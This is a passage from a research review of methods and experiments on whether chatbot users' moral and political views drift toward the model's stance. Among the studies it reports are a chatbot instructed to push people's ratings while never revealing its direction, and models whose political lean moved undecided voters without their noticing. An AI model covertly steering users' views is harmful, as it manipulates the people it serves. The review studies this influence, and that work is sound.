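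Without a comparison group, researchers can test the slope against 1 − *R* instead of zero, where *R* is the reliability of the measurement. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, simulated blood pressure readings for 100 people. Starting pressure had no systematic effect on how far a treatment lowered it. The slope of the change on the starting value was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to −0.29. The sign is negative because they used the starting value, whereas a drift test uses the gap. A test against zero would have found an effect. With a reliability of 0.69, however, measurement error alone predicts a slope of −0.31, which is inside the interval.

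An older correction by Blomqvist estimates the real slope from the observed one. It is unbiased when the reliability is known, but Fontanari and Santos found that its variance was about twice that of the uncorrected slope with 100 people, and that it became unstable with fewer than 50. The reliability estimate must also cover the same time span as the study, because a figure from a single session will be too high if people's answers fluctuate over several weeks, as the value rankings in Shotland's therapy study did.

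Another remedy is to measure users twice before they start, using one set of answers to calculate the gap and the other to calculate the change, so that the two quantities no longer share an error. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, warn that errors in two measurements taken close together may be correlated. Someone in a bleak mood might answer more harshly both times, so it would be better to leave some days between the two. This method also somewhat understates how much users really close the gap, because the measured starting gap still contains error.

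The two baselines can use different questions, so that people don't just repeat remembered answers. Rahman and colleagues split a 57-item questionnaire into three forms with no items in common. But average scores differed between forms by up to 0.37 points on a six-point scale, which could easily be mistaken for drift. The researchers therefore varied the order in which participants received the forms and adjusted for the differences.

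More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* reports that latent change score models, which try to separate true scores from error, still show regression to the mean when researchers regress the change on the starting value. Shuffling the users' second answers is also a poor test. Fontanari and Santos point out that it compares the data with a scenario nobody expects, in which people's final positions are unrelated to their initial ones.

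### The cost of a wrong reference

The measured stance may also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a model shifts its users by an amount *a* along some true direction, and the measured direction is at an angle θ to it. The expected shift along the measured direction is then *a* cos θ. If the noise is equal in all directions, this error reduces the signal but not the noise, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/cos² θ.

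The next table assumes a true shift of 0.2 standard deviations and a study with two equal groups, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

| Cosine | Angle | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 390 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 480 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 800 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1,570 |
| 0.31 | 72° | 4,080 |

The last row uses the average correlation that Song and colleagues found between models' value rankings in a questionnaire and in everyday replies. If the reference direction comes from the questionnaire but the replies are what influence users, the measured shift is about a third of its full size and the study needs about ten times as many users. A random direction across ten values would have an average absolute cosine of 0.26, so the questionnaire's main advantage over a random direction is that it usually gets the sign right.

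This correlation is only a rough guide, because it is the cosine between two profiles after subtracting each profile's own average, whereas the reference direction starts from the users' average. If both measures of the model differ from the users in the same way, the cosine between the two reference directions could be much higher than 0.31.

Wording is a smaller source of error than using the wrong kind of measure. In Huang's graded ratings, real differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance in answers to a single form, depending on the configuration. If the rest is random error, the cosine between the measured and true profiles is about the square root of that share, or 0.89 to 0.98. A test using a reference based on one form would then need at most 27% more users than a test using an error-free one.

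Random error matters more when the model's stance is close to the users'. The typical spread between Huang's forms is 0.14, and an error of that size on each of ten questions gives a combined error about 0.44 long. If **m** − **c** is also 0.44 long, the cosine falls to about 0.71 and the required sample doubles. Averaging over 24 forms would reduce the error on each question to about 0.03 and raise the cosine to 0.98. It would be sensible to use a reference direction only if its length is several times the combined error.

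When the reference is uncertain, a test for change in any direction may work better. Aston and Kirch (2014), in *Efficiency of change point tests in high dimensional settings*, show that a test along one chosen direction is more powerful than a general test only if the true change lies inside a cone around that direction. With ten questions and the assumptions in the table, the general test needs about 810 people per group, so the directional test is better only when the cosine is above 0.7. But the general test can't show that users moved toward the model. A study could run both tests. If only the general test detects a change, the model might be moving people somewhere other than its measured stance.

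People answer some questions less consistently than others, so noise is rarely equal in all directions. According to *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021), the most powerful single direction is **Σ**⁻¹**μ**, where **μ** is the expected shift and **Σ** holds the variances and covariances of the noise. This gives noisy questions less weight. Suppose the model is one point above the users on each of two questions and the noise variances are 1 and 4. The best weights are 1 and 0.25, and weighting the questions equally would require 56% more people for the same power. The weighted result no longer measures the shift in scale points, so researchers should use it to detect a shift and the plain projection to report its size.

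### Controls

Each control deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A group that reflects without a model | News, second thoughts and regression to the mean | Whether any chatbot would have had the same effect |
| A group that reads a fixed text | The effect of seeing considerations written down | Influence through considerations that the text and the model share |
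| A group that uses a second model with a different stance | Movement that any chatbot would cause | Whether either model's influence is a bad thing |
| A group whose model argues for an assigned stance | A measure too insensitive to detect a shift | Whether the default stance moves anyone |
| A stance fixed before anyone sees user data | A reference chosen because it fits the results | Error in the measured stance |

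When conversation is compared with reading a fixed text, the text's content determines which effects the comparison measures. Rahman and colleagues had three models restate the considerations already present in each dilemma, then merged the results into one text. Anything a chatbot added in conversation therefore counted toward the conversation's effect. If the text had included considerations the chatbot tends to emphasise, the comparison would have subtracted part of the influence that a drift test is meant to measure. Conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time could explain some of the difference.

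A third option is to show people in the comparison group someone else's conversation with the same model. They would see the considerations it usually raises but not replies tailored to them. Rahman and colleagues made a related comparison, checking whether the advice people wrote resembled their own conversation more than another participant's conversation about the same dilemma.

Researchers who study families face a similar problem. A mother and daughter can have similar interests just because those interests are common among women, so *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* compares real families with 1,000 sets of randomly re-matched ones. An equivalent chatbot study would randomly assign people to model A or model B and test whether each group moves more toward its own model than the other group does.

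Users of model A can move toward A and model B at the same time, so a shift toward A isn't enough to show that they are drifting toward A in particular. If the cosine between the two reference directions is 0.9, a shift of 0.20 toward A is also a shift of 0.18 toward B. Only the difference between the directions can separate the two models, and its length is √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. If both models shift their users by the same amount, comparing the two groups takes about five times as many people per group as comparing one of them with users who don't move. Researchers should therefore choose models that clearly disagree on the questions used, such as one that strongly favours assisted dying and one that is lukewarm about it.

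When experimenters tell a model which position to argue for, they know which direction to test without measuring the model's stance. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used this design and found shifts in the assigned direction, but none after control chats. Finding no drift toward a model's default stance means little if the same study can't detect the effect of an assigned one. Even if it can, researchers can't assume that the default has a similar effect, since a model told to persuade will argue harder than one helping someone think.

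Researchers should publish the model's measured stance **m**, its error and the formula for the direction **d** before seeing any user data. Otherwise they could try several questionnaires, free-text measures and ways of weighting the questions, each of which could give a different direction to test. If they test ten unrelated directions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The users' average **c** has to come from the study itself, but researchers can calculate it from everyone's first answers before looking at the second ones.

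### When the model has good reasons

A user may move toward the model's stance because the model gave a good argument. Someone who had never considered that dying patients sometimes feel pressure from relatives might reasonably become more cautious about assisted dying after the model mentions it. If the model's stance is also cautious, this change counts as drift, although the user may regard it as learning.

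Luskin and colleagues count a change in someone's attitudes as an improvement if it brings the person closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would have with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes, so no control can show directly whether drift has made people's views better or worse.

The paper tests this indirectly by looking at many issues together. Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would regularly pull groups toward the views of their advantaged members, while the merits of the arguments would favour those views only about half the time. Groups moved toward them in 45% to 48% of cases. This reasoning works less well for chatbots. A model trained on a vast amount of moral argument might have a well-supported position on most questions, and users would then move steadily toward its positions even if only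 good reasons persuaded them.

Comparing two models gives more information. Suppose people start at 4 on average, and those who use model A move up while those who use model B move down. Because people were randomly assigned to a model, the two groups' full-consideration attitudes should have the same average, and at most one group can have moved closer to it on average. Both groups may still have heard good arguments, but their final attitudes depended on which ones they heard. This is the facilitator problem, and it would be a concern even if every argument were sound.

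Assigning stances to the model can show something similar. If a model can make people either stricter or more lenient, depending on which side it is told to argue, then being persuaded by it is poor evidence that its conclusion is right. A comparison group that reflects alone is less informative on this point. If that group's views don't change, the model made a difference, but it may have done so by offering an excellent argument that people wouldn't have found by themselves.

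Following a model without understanding its reasons can also be reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that it is generally rational to give half the weight to advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Averaging two independent guesses tends to cancel their errors. But moral questions have no agreed answers for checking the adviser's accuracy, and a model that mirrors its users isn't independent of them. Even if deference helps each person, many people who defer to the same model will share its mistakes.

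Researchers could separate deference from reasoning by showing one group only the model's verdict and another only its arguments, without mentioning AI. Any change of opinion in the first group would have to come from deference. They could also score the quality of the arguments in each conversation. In three large deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support voiced in a discussion predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their arguments well. This suggests that reasons matter to people, but not that only good reasons persuade them, since a well-justified argument can still leave out half the considerations.

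A follow-up could test for such omissions by having users read the best arguments against the model's position some weeks after the conversation and then answer the questions again. If users shifted because the model gave them a one-sided selection of considerations, part of the shift should reverse, and they should move more than people who read the same text but never used the model. A shift that lasts would be harder to interpret, because people also stick to views out of habit.

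## What experiments with people show about the direction of movement

Researchers can know a model's position before an experiment by assigning it or measuring it. Most experiments with people have used assigned positions, so they can show that a model moves people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, but not that its default stance moves them. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test for drift. It measured the political lean of 18 models and then had voters talk with three popular ones. Some newer experiments gave the models no side to argue and found that users moved in a common direction, but did not measure where the models stood on the same questions.

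### Advice, co-writing and conformity

In early experiments by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas shifted people's judgments toward the position it expressed, according to Rahman and colleagues. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) add in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that people underestimated this influence. Krügel and colleagues call ChatGPT's advice "inconsistent" in their title, so people had no single position to drift toward.

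In co-writing experiments, people wrote about a debated issue with help from an AI assistant that researchers had set up to favour one side. Their own attitudes then leaned towards that side. In a later study of this kind by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, most participants didn't notice the influence, and warning them didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant also shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

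Venerina and colleagues tested whether 165 people in Russia would conform to others' moral verdicts. Participants heard other answers to 18 dilemmas before giving their own, and on 12 of them those answers went against the usual view. The answers came from six actors on a video call, an "AI" that only stated its choice, or an "AI" that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A hidden operator played the AI's lines from recordings, so the experiment didn't involve any model's default stance.

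On a scale where lower scores mean more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Conformity with the actors was partly public, because 56% of spoken answers in that group differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. The scale is hard to interpret because its reference answers come from a control group that heard no other answers, yet closeness to them counts as conformity. At most, the experiment shows that reasons make an AI's moral verdict more persuasive.

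### Models that follow one moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles and another utilitarian ones. They then measured whether people became more deontological or more utilitarian after talking to the model.

A standard dilemma can't measure these two inclinations separately. Someone who refuses to harm one person to save five might feel strongly bound by a rule against harm, or might care little about how many people are saved. Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates the two inclinations with pairs of dilemmas. In ten "incongruent" dilemmas, the harm produces a better overall outcome, so it is acceptable under one theory and wrong under the other. In ten "congruent" ones, a similar harm does too little good to be justified, so it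 is wrong under both.

Let *U* be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and let *D* be the probability that they reject the harm on principle when outcomes don't decide the matter. Then

*P*(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*P*(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

Suppose Ana rejects the harm in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and four of ten incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ben rejects it in four of each, so his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.4. They look identical on the incongruent dilemmas alone, but Ana cares about both outcomes and rules, while Ben ignores outcomes and has only a moderate objection to harm. If someone always follows outcomes, *U* is 1 and *D* is undefined, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude the few people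 who did this.

#### Shifts that lasted two weeks

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with the deontological or the utilitarian model and then answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered all 20 alone again. The scores below are standardised, so one unit is one standard deviation across all participants and sessions.

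| Model's assigned theory | Inclination measured | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontology | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarianism | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarianism | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised participants' inclination toward its own theory by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the other inclination changed little. Two weeks later, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. The researchers assigned people to models at random and the groups started out almost the same, so measurement error is unlikely to explain why they moved apart.

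Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the models' arguments, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may have remembered their conclusion about each one without changing their general outlook. A final session with new dilemmas would help separate these explanations. Also, 34 of the 160 people who started did not complete all three sessions, and those who disliked the model may have been more likely to drop out.

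Unlike the first experiment, the second included a group that didn't use AI. Its 274 American participants answered the dilemmas once, either alone or after discussing them with one of the models. Compared with people who answered alone, those who used the deontological model scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.60 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.61 standard deviations and had no clear effect on deontological inclination.

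These participants then rated 11 other policies that the models had not been told to promote, including one to legalise euthanasia and physician-assisted dying. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the deontological model changed these ratings by raising people's deontological inclination. This indirect effect lowered agreement with the euthanasia policy by an estimated 0.22 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49) and agreement with abortion freedom by 0.52 points. The utilitarian model had no significant indirect effect on ratings of any policy.

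These estimates depend partly on the correlation between people's deontological scores and their policy views. Religious participants, for example, might score higher on deontology and oppose euthanasia for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings directly would be better evidence, because random assignment protects that comparison from this problem. All 11 policies were also described as new, so people who had become more wary of doing harm might have preferred to leave things as they were.

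### Chats that pushed each person toward the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each case, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the case again. Half the chats were about the case, and the others were about neutral topics such as whether cats or dogs are better.

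The chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, was instructed to argue for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was also instructed never to reveal which direction it was arguing for.

The chatbot shifted people's ratings both when it argued for leniency and when it argued for strictness. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the leniency chats fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of these people had strictness chats, where ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of the cases paired with neutral chats barely changed on average. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one.

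Regression to the mean is a serious problem for this design because the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings toward the middle, where they would tend to drift anyway. Averaging the high and low ratings from the neutral chats hides this drift, since rises and falls cancel. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral cases by starting rating. Neither group changed significantly right after the chat, which suggests that the chatbot's immediate effect was real. But the high ratings in the neutral condition later fell on their own, before the follow-up.

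Some of the lasting effect could therefore be regression to the mean. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not significant. A more convincing follow-up test would compare the full change from the first rating to the last, separately for people whose first ratings were high and those whose were low.

This experiment also differs from drift toward a default stance because the chatbot had no fixed position of its own. It could push two users who discussed the same manager in opposite directions, so there was no common stance from which to calculate gap closing. The result does show that short conversations can move moral judgments either way.

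### How quickly assigned stances work and how long they last

Political experiments with assigned stances have been larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved agreement 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more than a written message did, which implies effects of about 10 and 7 points. One month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

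*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tracked what people wrote during each conversation. Their expressed positions moved toward the model's side from one turn to the next, though more slowly on political topics. A drift study could use the same method to see whether a user adopts the model's view all at once or gradually. But users may express agreement partly out of politeness, so the study would still need to ask for their views before and after the chat.

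### A lean measured before the conversations

Potter and colleagues first asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 100 times each. Sixteen picked Biden every time. The other two, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Alpaca, picked him 74 and 84 times. The researchers had designed the prompt to prevent refusals, and forced choices like this can give a misleading picture of a model's views.

The researchers therefore also asked the models what each candidate's policies were on 45 topics, what good those policies did and what harm they did. Each model answered each of the 270 questions ten times, for 48,600 answers in total.

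| Average over the 18 models | Biden's policies | Trump's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to describe negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Refused to describe positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Length of answers on positive effects | 170 words | 147 words |
| Length of answers on negative effects | 144 words | 165 words |

All of these differences favour Biden. The descriptions may still have been accurate and fair, since one candidate's policies might really have had more benefits, but a drift test requires only the direction in which the models leaned.

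The researchers then recruited 935 registered US voters. Of these, 695 had a five-turn conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about the candidates' policies, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. All three models still favoured Biden in conversation, whichever candidate the participant supported, though more strongly with Biden supporters.

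Participants who talked to a model divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. They gave Biden an average of 50.8 points before and 52.4 after. If we count each person as a vote for the candidate they leaned toward, Biden's margin rose from 0.7% to 4.6%. Among 695 people, that equals about 27 undecided voters choosing Biden.

| Starting position | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
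|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden supporters | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Regression to the mean could raise the Trump supporters' scores, but it should also lower the Biden supporters' scores, and those stayed the same. The comparison with the writing group is stronger evidence. Claude's users ended up 1.7 points closer to Biden than the writing group did, Llama's users 1.5 points closer and GPT-4's users 2.3 points closer. These differences are adjusted for starting positions, and all three were statistically significant.

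#### Did a stronger lean move people further?

If the models' lean caused the shift, more slanted replies should generally have moved people more. Potter and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score the replies in each conversation from −1 (for Biden) to 1 (for Trump). Among neutral voters, the correlation between this score and the change in support for Biden was −0.369 (*p* = 0.002), so people who read more pro-Biden replies tended to move further toward Biden. Among supporters of either candidate, the correlation was close to zero.

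The result for neutral voters is encouraging but fragile. The published correlations and *p*-values imply that only about 70 people started out neutral, so the 24.3% who moved to Biden were about 17 people. The replies also depended on what participants wrote, so a neutral voter who was already warming to Biden might have asked more about his achievements and received more favourable replies.

Comparing the three models avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to them. Among neutral voters, models with stronger leans had larger effects. Llama, which leaned most, raised support for Biden to 57.0, Claude raised it to 52.6, and GPT-4, which leaned least, had no significant effect. Among Trump supporters, though, Llama had the smallest effect. Some of them complained that the models were biased, and a few moved further toward Trump. A strong lean may attract undecided people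 and put off opponents, in which case the relationship between users' distance from a model and their movement would not be linear.

This experiment is the best existing evidence that people move toward a model's measured default, but it covers only one political choice. All three models also leaned toward the same candidate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their lean from the effect of discussing policy with any chatbot. Including a model that favoured Trump would have allowed a better comparison. The models are several generations old, and no one seems to have published a direct replication.

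### Models with no assigned side

In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far" on a scale from 0 to 10. They then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes or recorded their own views without it. GPT-4o either had no assigned stance or had to maintain one of the two positions, but it was not told to persuade participants.

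People moved toward whichever stance the researchers had assigned to GPT-4o, but they moved further when that stance was pro-feminist. GPT-4o also moved people in the pro-feminist direction when it had no assigned stance. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model has a pro-feminist baseline that helps it argue that side.

This explanation is plausible, and other research has found that GPT models lean left. But it would be circular to infer the model's lean from the way its users moved and then use that lean to explain their movement. Pro-feminist arguments might also be easier to accept for reasons unrelated to the model's default. Asking GPT-4o the same question many times with no opinion in the prompt would have measured its default independently.

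In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, on issues such as taxes, climate and how chatbots should behave.

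The average changes in opinion were positively associated with those in deliberative polls (*p* = 0.02 for the US political questions and 0.01 for the ones about chatbots). The travel chats showed no such association. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, because deliberative polls expose people to balanced information and opposing views. They didn't compare the changes with the models' own positions on the proposals, so the changes could also be drift toward those positions. Both interpretations could be true if the models' positions resemble the ones people reach after deliberating.

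The six models had similar effects. This could mean that they share a default stance, or that any competent chatbot would raise similar considerations. The spread of opinions is more informative about drift. If everyone moved a tenth of the way toward one fixed position, the standard deviation of their answers would shrink by a tenth. Instead, it rose by about 0.1 points on the 0–10 scale, although the difference from the control group was not significant (*p* = 0.07). So there is no sign that people were converging on a shared position, even if their averages moved in a common direction.

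### A shift in values without recommendations

Rahman and colleagues tested a subtler kind of influence in September 2026. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Participants completed a short form of Schwartz's values questionnaire after each dilemma.

Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of the participants talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The models had instructions to act as the participants' thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend", and the instructions named no values. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

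The main outcome was "personal focus", the weight people gave to their own interests and freedom relative to their concern for others and for social order. Compared with the readers, it rose on a six-point scale by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini. Most of the rise came from Self-Enhancement, the group of values that covers achievement and power, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points.

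Concern for others hardly fell in the raw ratings. It lost priority because people rated other values higher, so it would be misleading to report that users had become less caring.

By the third dilemma, the differences from the readers had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. In Lyu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the shifts were still large after two weeks. The models in that study argued for a theory across 20 dilemmas, and the follow-up repeated those dilemmas. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so remembered answers couldn't make a shift look lasting. Their result may mean that a conversation briefly brings certain values to mind without changing what people care about in general.

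Participants also didn't become more alike; relative to the readers, the directions of their value profiles became slightly more varied after the conversations (*p* = 0.037). Their advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation but didn't become more similar to other participants' advice. How much they liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far their values shifted, so user ratings would be a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

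#### The missing measurement

Rahman and colleagues explain the shift by citing earlier audits, which found that commercial models express the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. These societies tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement. But the researchers did not give the three models the values questionnaire or code the values in their replies. The appendix reports checks on the questionnaire forms, the spread of people's answers and their opinions of the models, but no measurement of the models' own values.

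The values that other studies have found in models give conflicting predictions. On Schwartz's circle, people moved to within 20° to 30° of Self-Enhancement.

| Possible reference | Where it points | What it would have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire scores in *STONIC*, with self-direction, universalism and benevolence at the top and power at the bottom | Roughly between Openness to Change and Self-Transcendence | Movement in nearly the wrong direction, with a projected shift of about −0.3 to −0.4 of the distance people moved |
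| Autonomy, the value that models mention most in Russo and colleagues' study | Openness to Change | Movement in the right direction, but capturing only a third to a half of the distance |
| Everyday replies in Song and colleagues' study, where power ranks higher than in questionnaires | Closer to Self-Enhancement than the questionnaire does | Probably a better match, though the size is unknown |

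The everyday replies look most promising because two of the three Self-Enhancement items on each form concern power. But the evidence is mixed, because hedonism, which Rahman and colleagues count toward personal focus, ranked lower in those replies than in the questionnaire.

These comparisons are also rough because the table uses the models' profiles without subtracting the users' average. All four groups of participants initially gave slightly more weight to social values than to personal ones. If the models gave social values less weight than the participants did, the questionnaire could have predicted the right direction after all. The studies also tested different models, whose profiles may not apply to the three used here.

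The conversations could help settle the question. Each opened with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing and expressed no opinion, so the first replies are samples of what each model raises by default. Researchers could count how often these replies mention career, money and independence compared with duties to a partner or family, and check whether the balance differs from what participants wrote before using AI.

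Even if participants' views shifted toward the model's default stance, the topic of the dilemmas could explain the shift. All three were about someone whose own plans conflicted with the wishes or needs of people close to them. Discussing those plans for ten minutes might bring ambition to mind whoever the conversation partner was. To check this, a comparison group could talk to a person, or to a model that raises more considerations about family.

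### Which studies test for drift

The table separates evidence that people can be moved from evidence that they move toward a model's default.

| Study | How researchers knew the model's position | What the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| Venerina and colleagues | They scripted it | Whether people conform to an AI's verdict |
| Lyu and colleagues | They assigned one of two moral theories | Whether people can be moved toward either theory |
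| Teng and colleagues | They assigned a direction for each person and case | Whether people can be made stricter or more lenient |
| Potter and colleagues | They measured it before the conversations | Movement toward a default, on one political choice |
| Frantzi and colleagues | They assigned it in two groups and inferred it in the third | Persuasion, and movement with an unmeasured default |
| Hewitt and colleagues | They did not measure it | Whether default models move people as deliberation does |
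| Rahman and colleagues | They inferred it from earlier audits | Whether default models shift value priorities |

None of these experiments measured a model's default moral stance across many questions and then tested whether users moved toward it. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to turn into such a test, because it covers 65 proposals and its data are public. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 have openly available weights, so researchers can still ask both models about every proposal under the original settings. They could then calculate how far each group moved toward its own model and toward the other one.

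This would work only if the two models disagree on enough of the proposals. The proposals are also about policy, and many depend on facts as much as values. A test of moral drift would need new participants and moral questions, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying.
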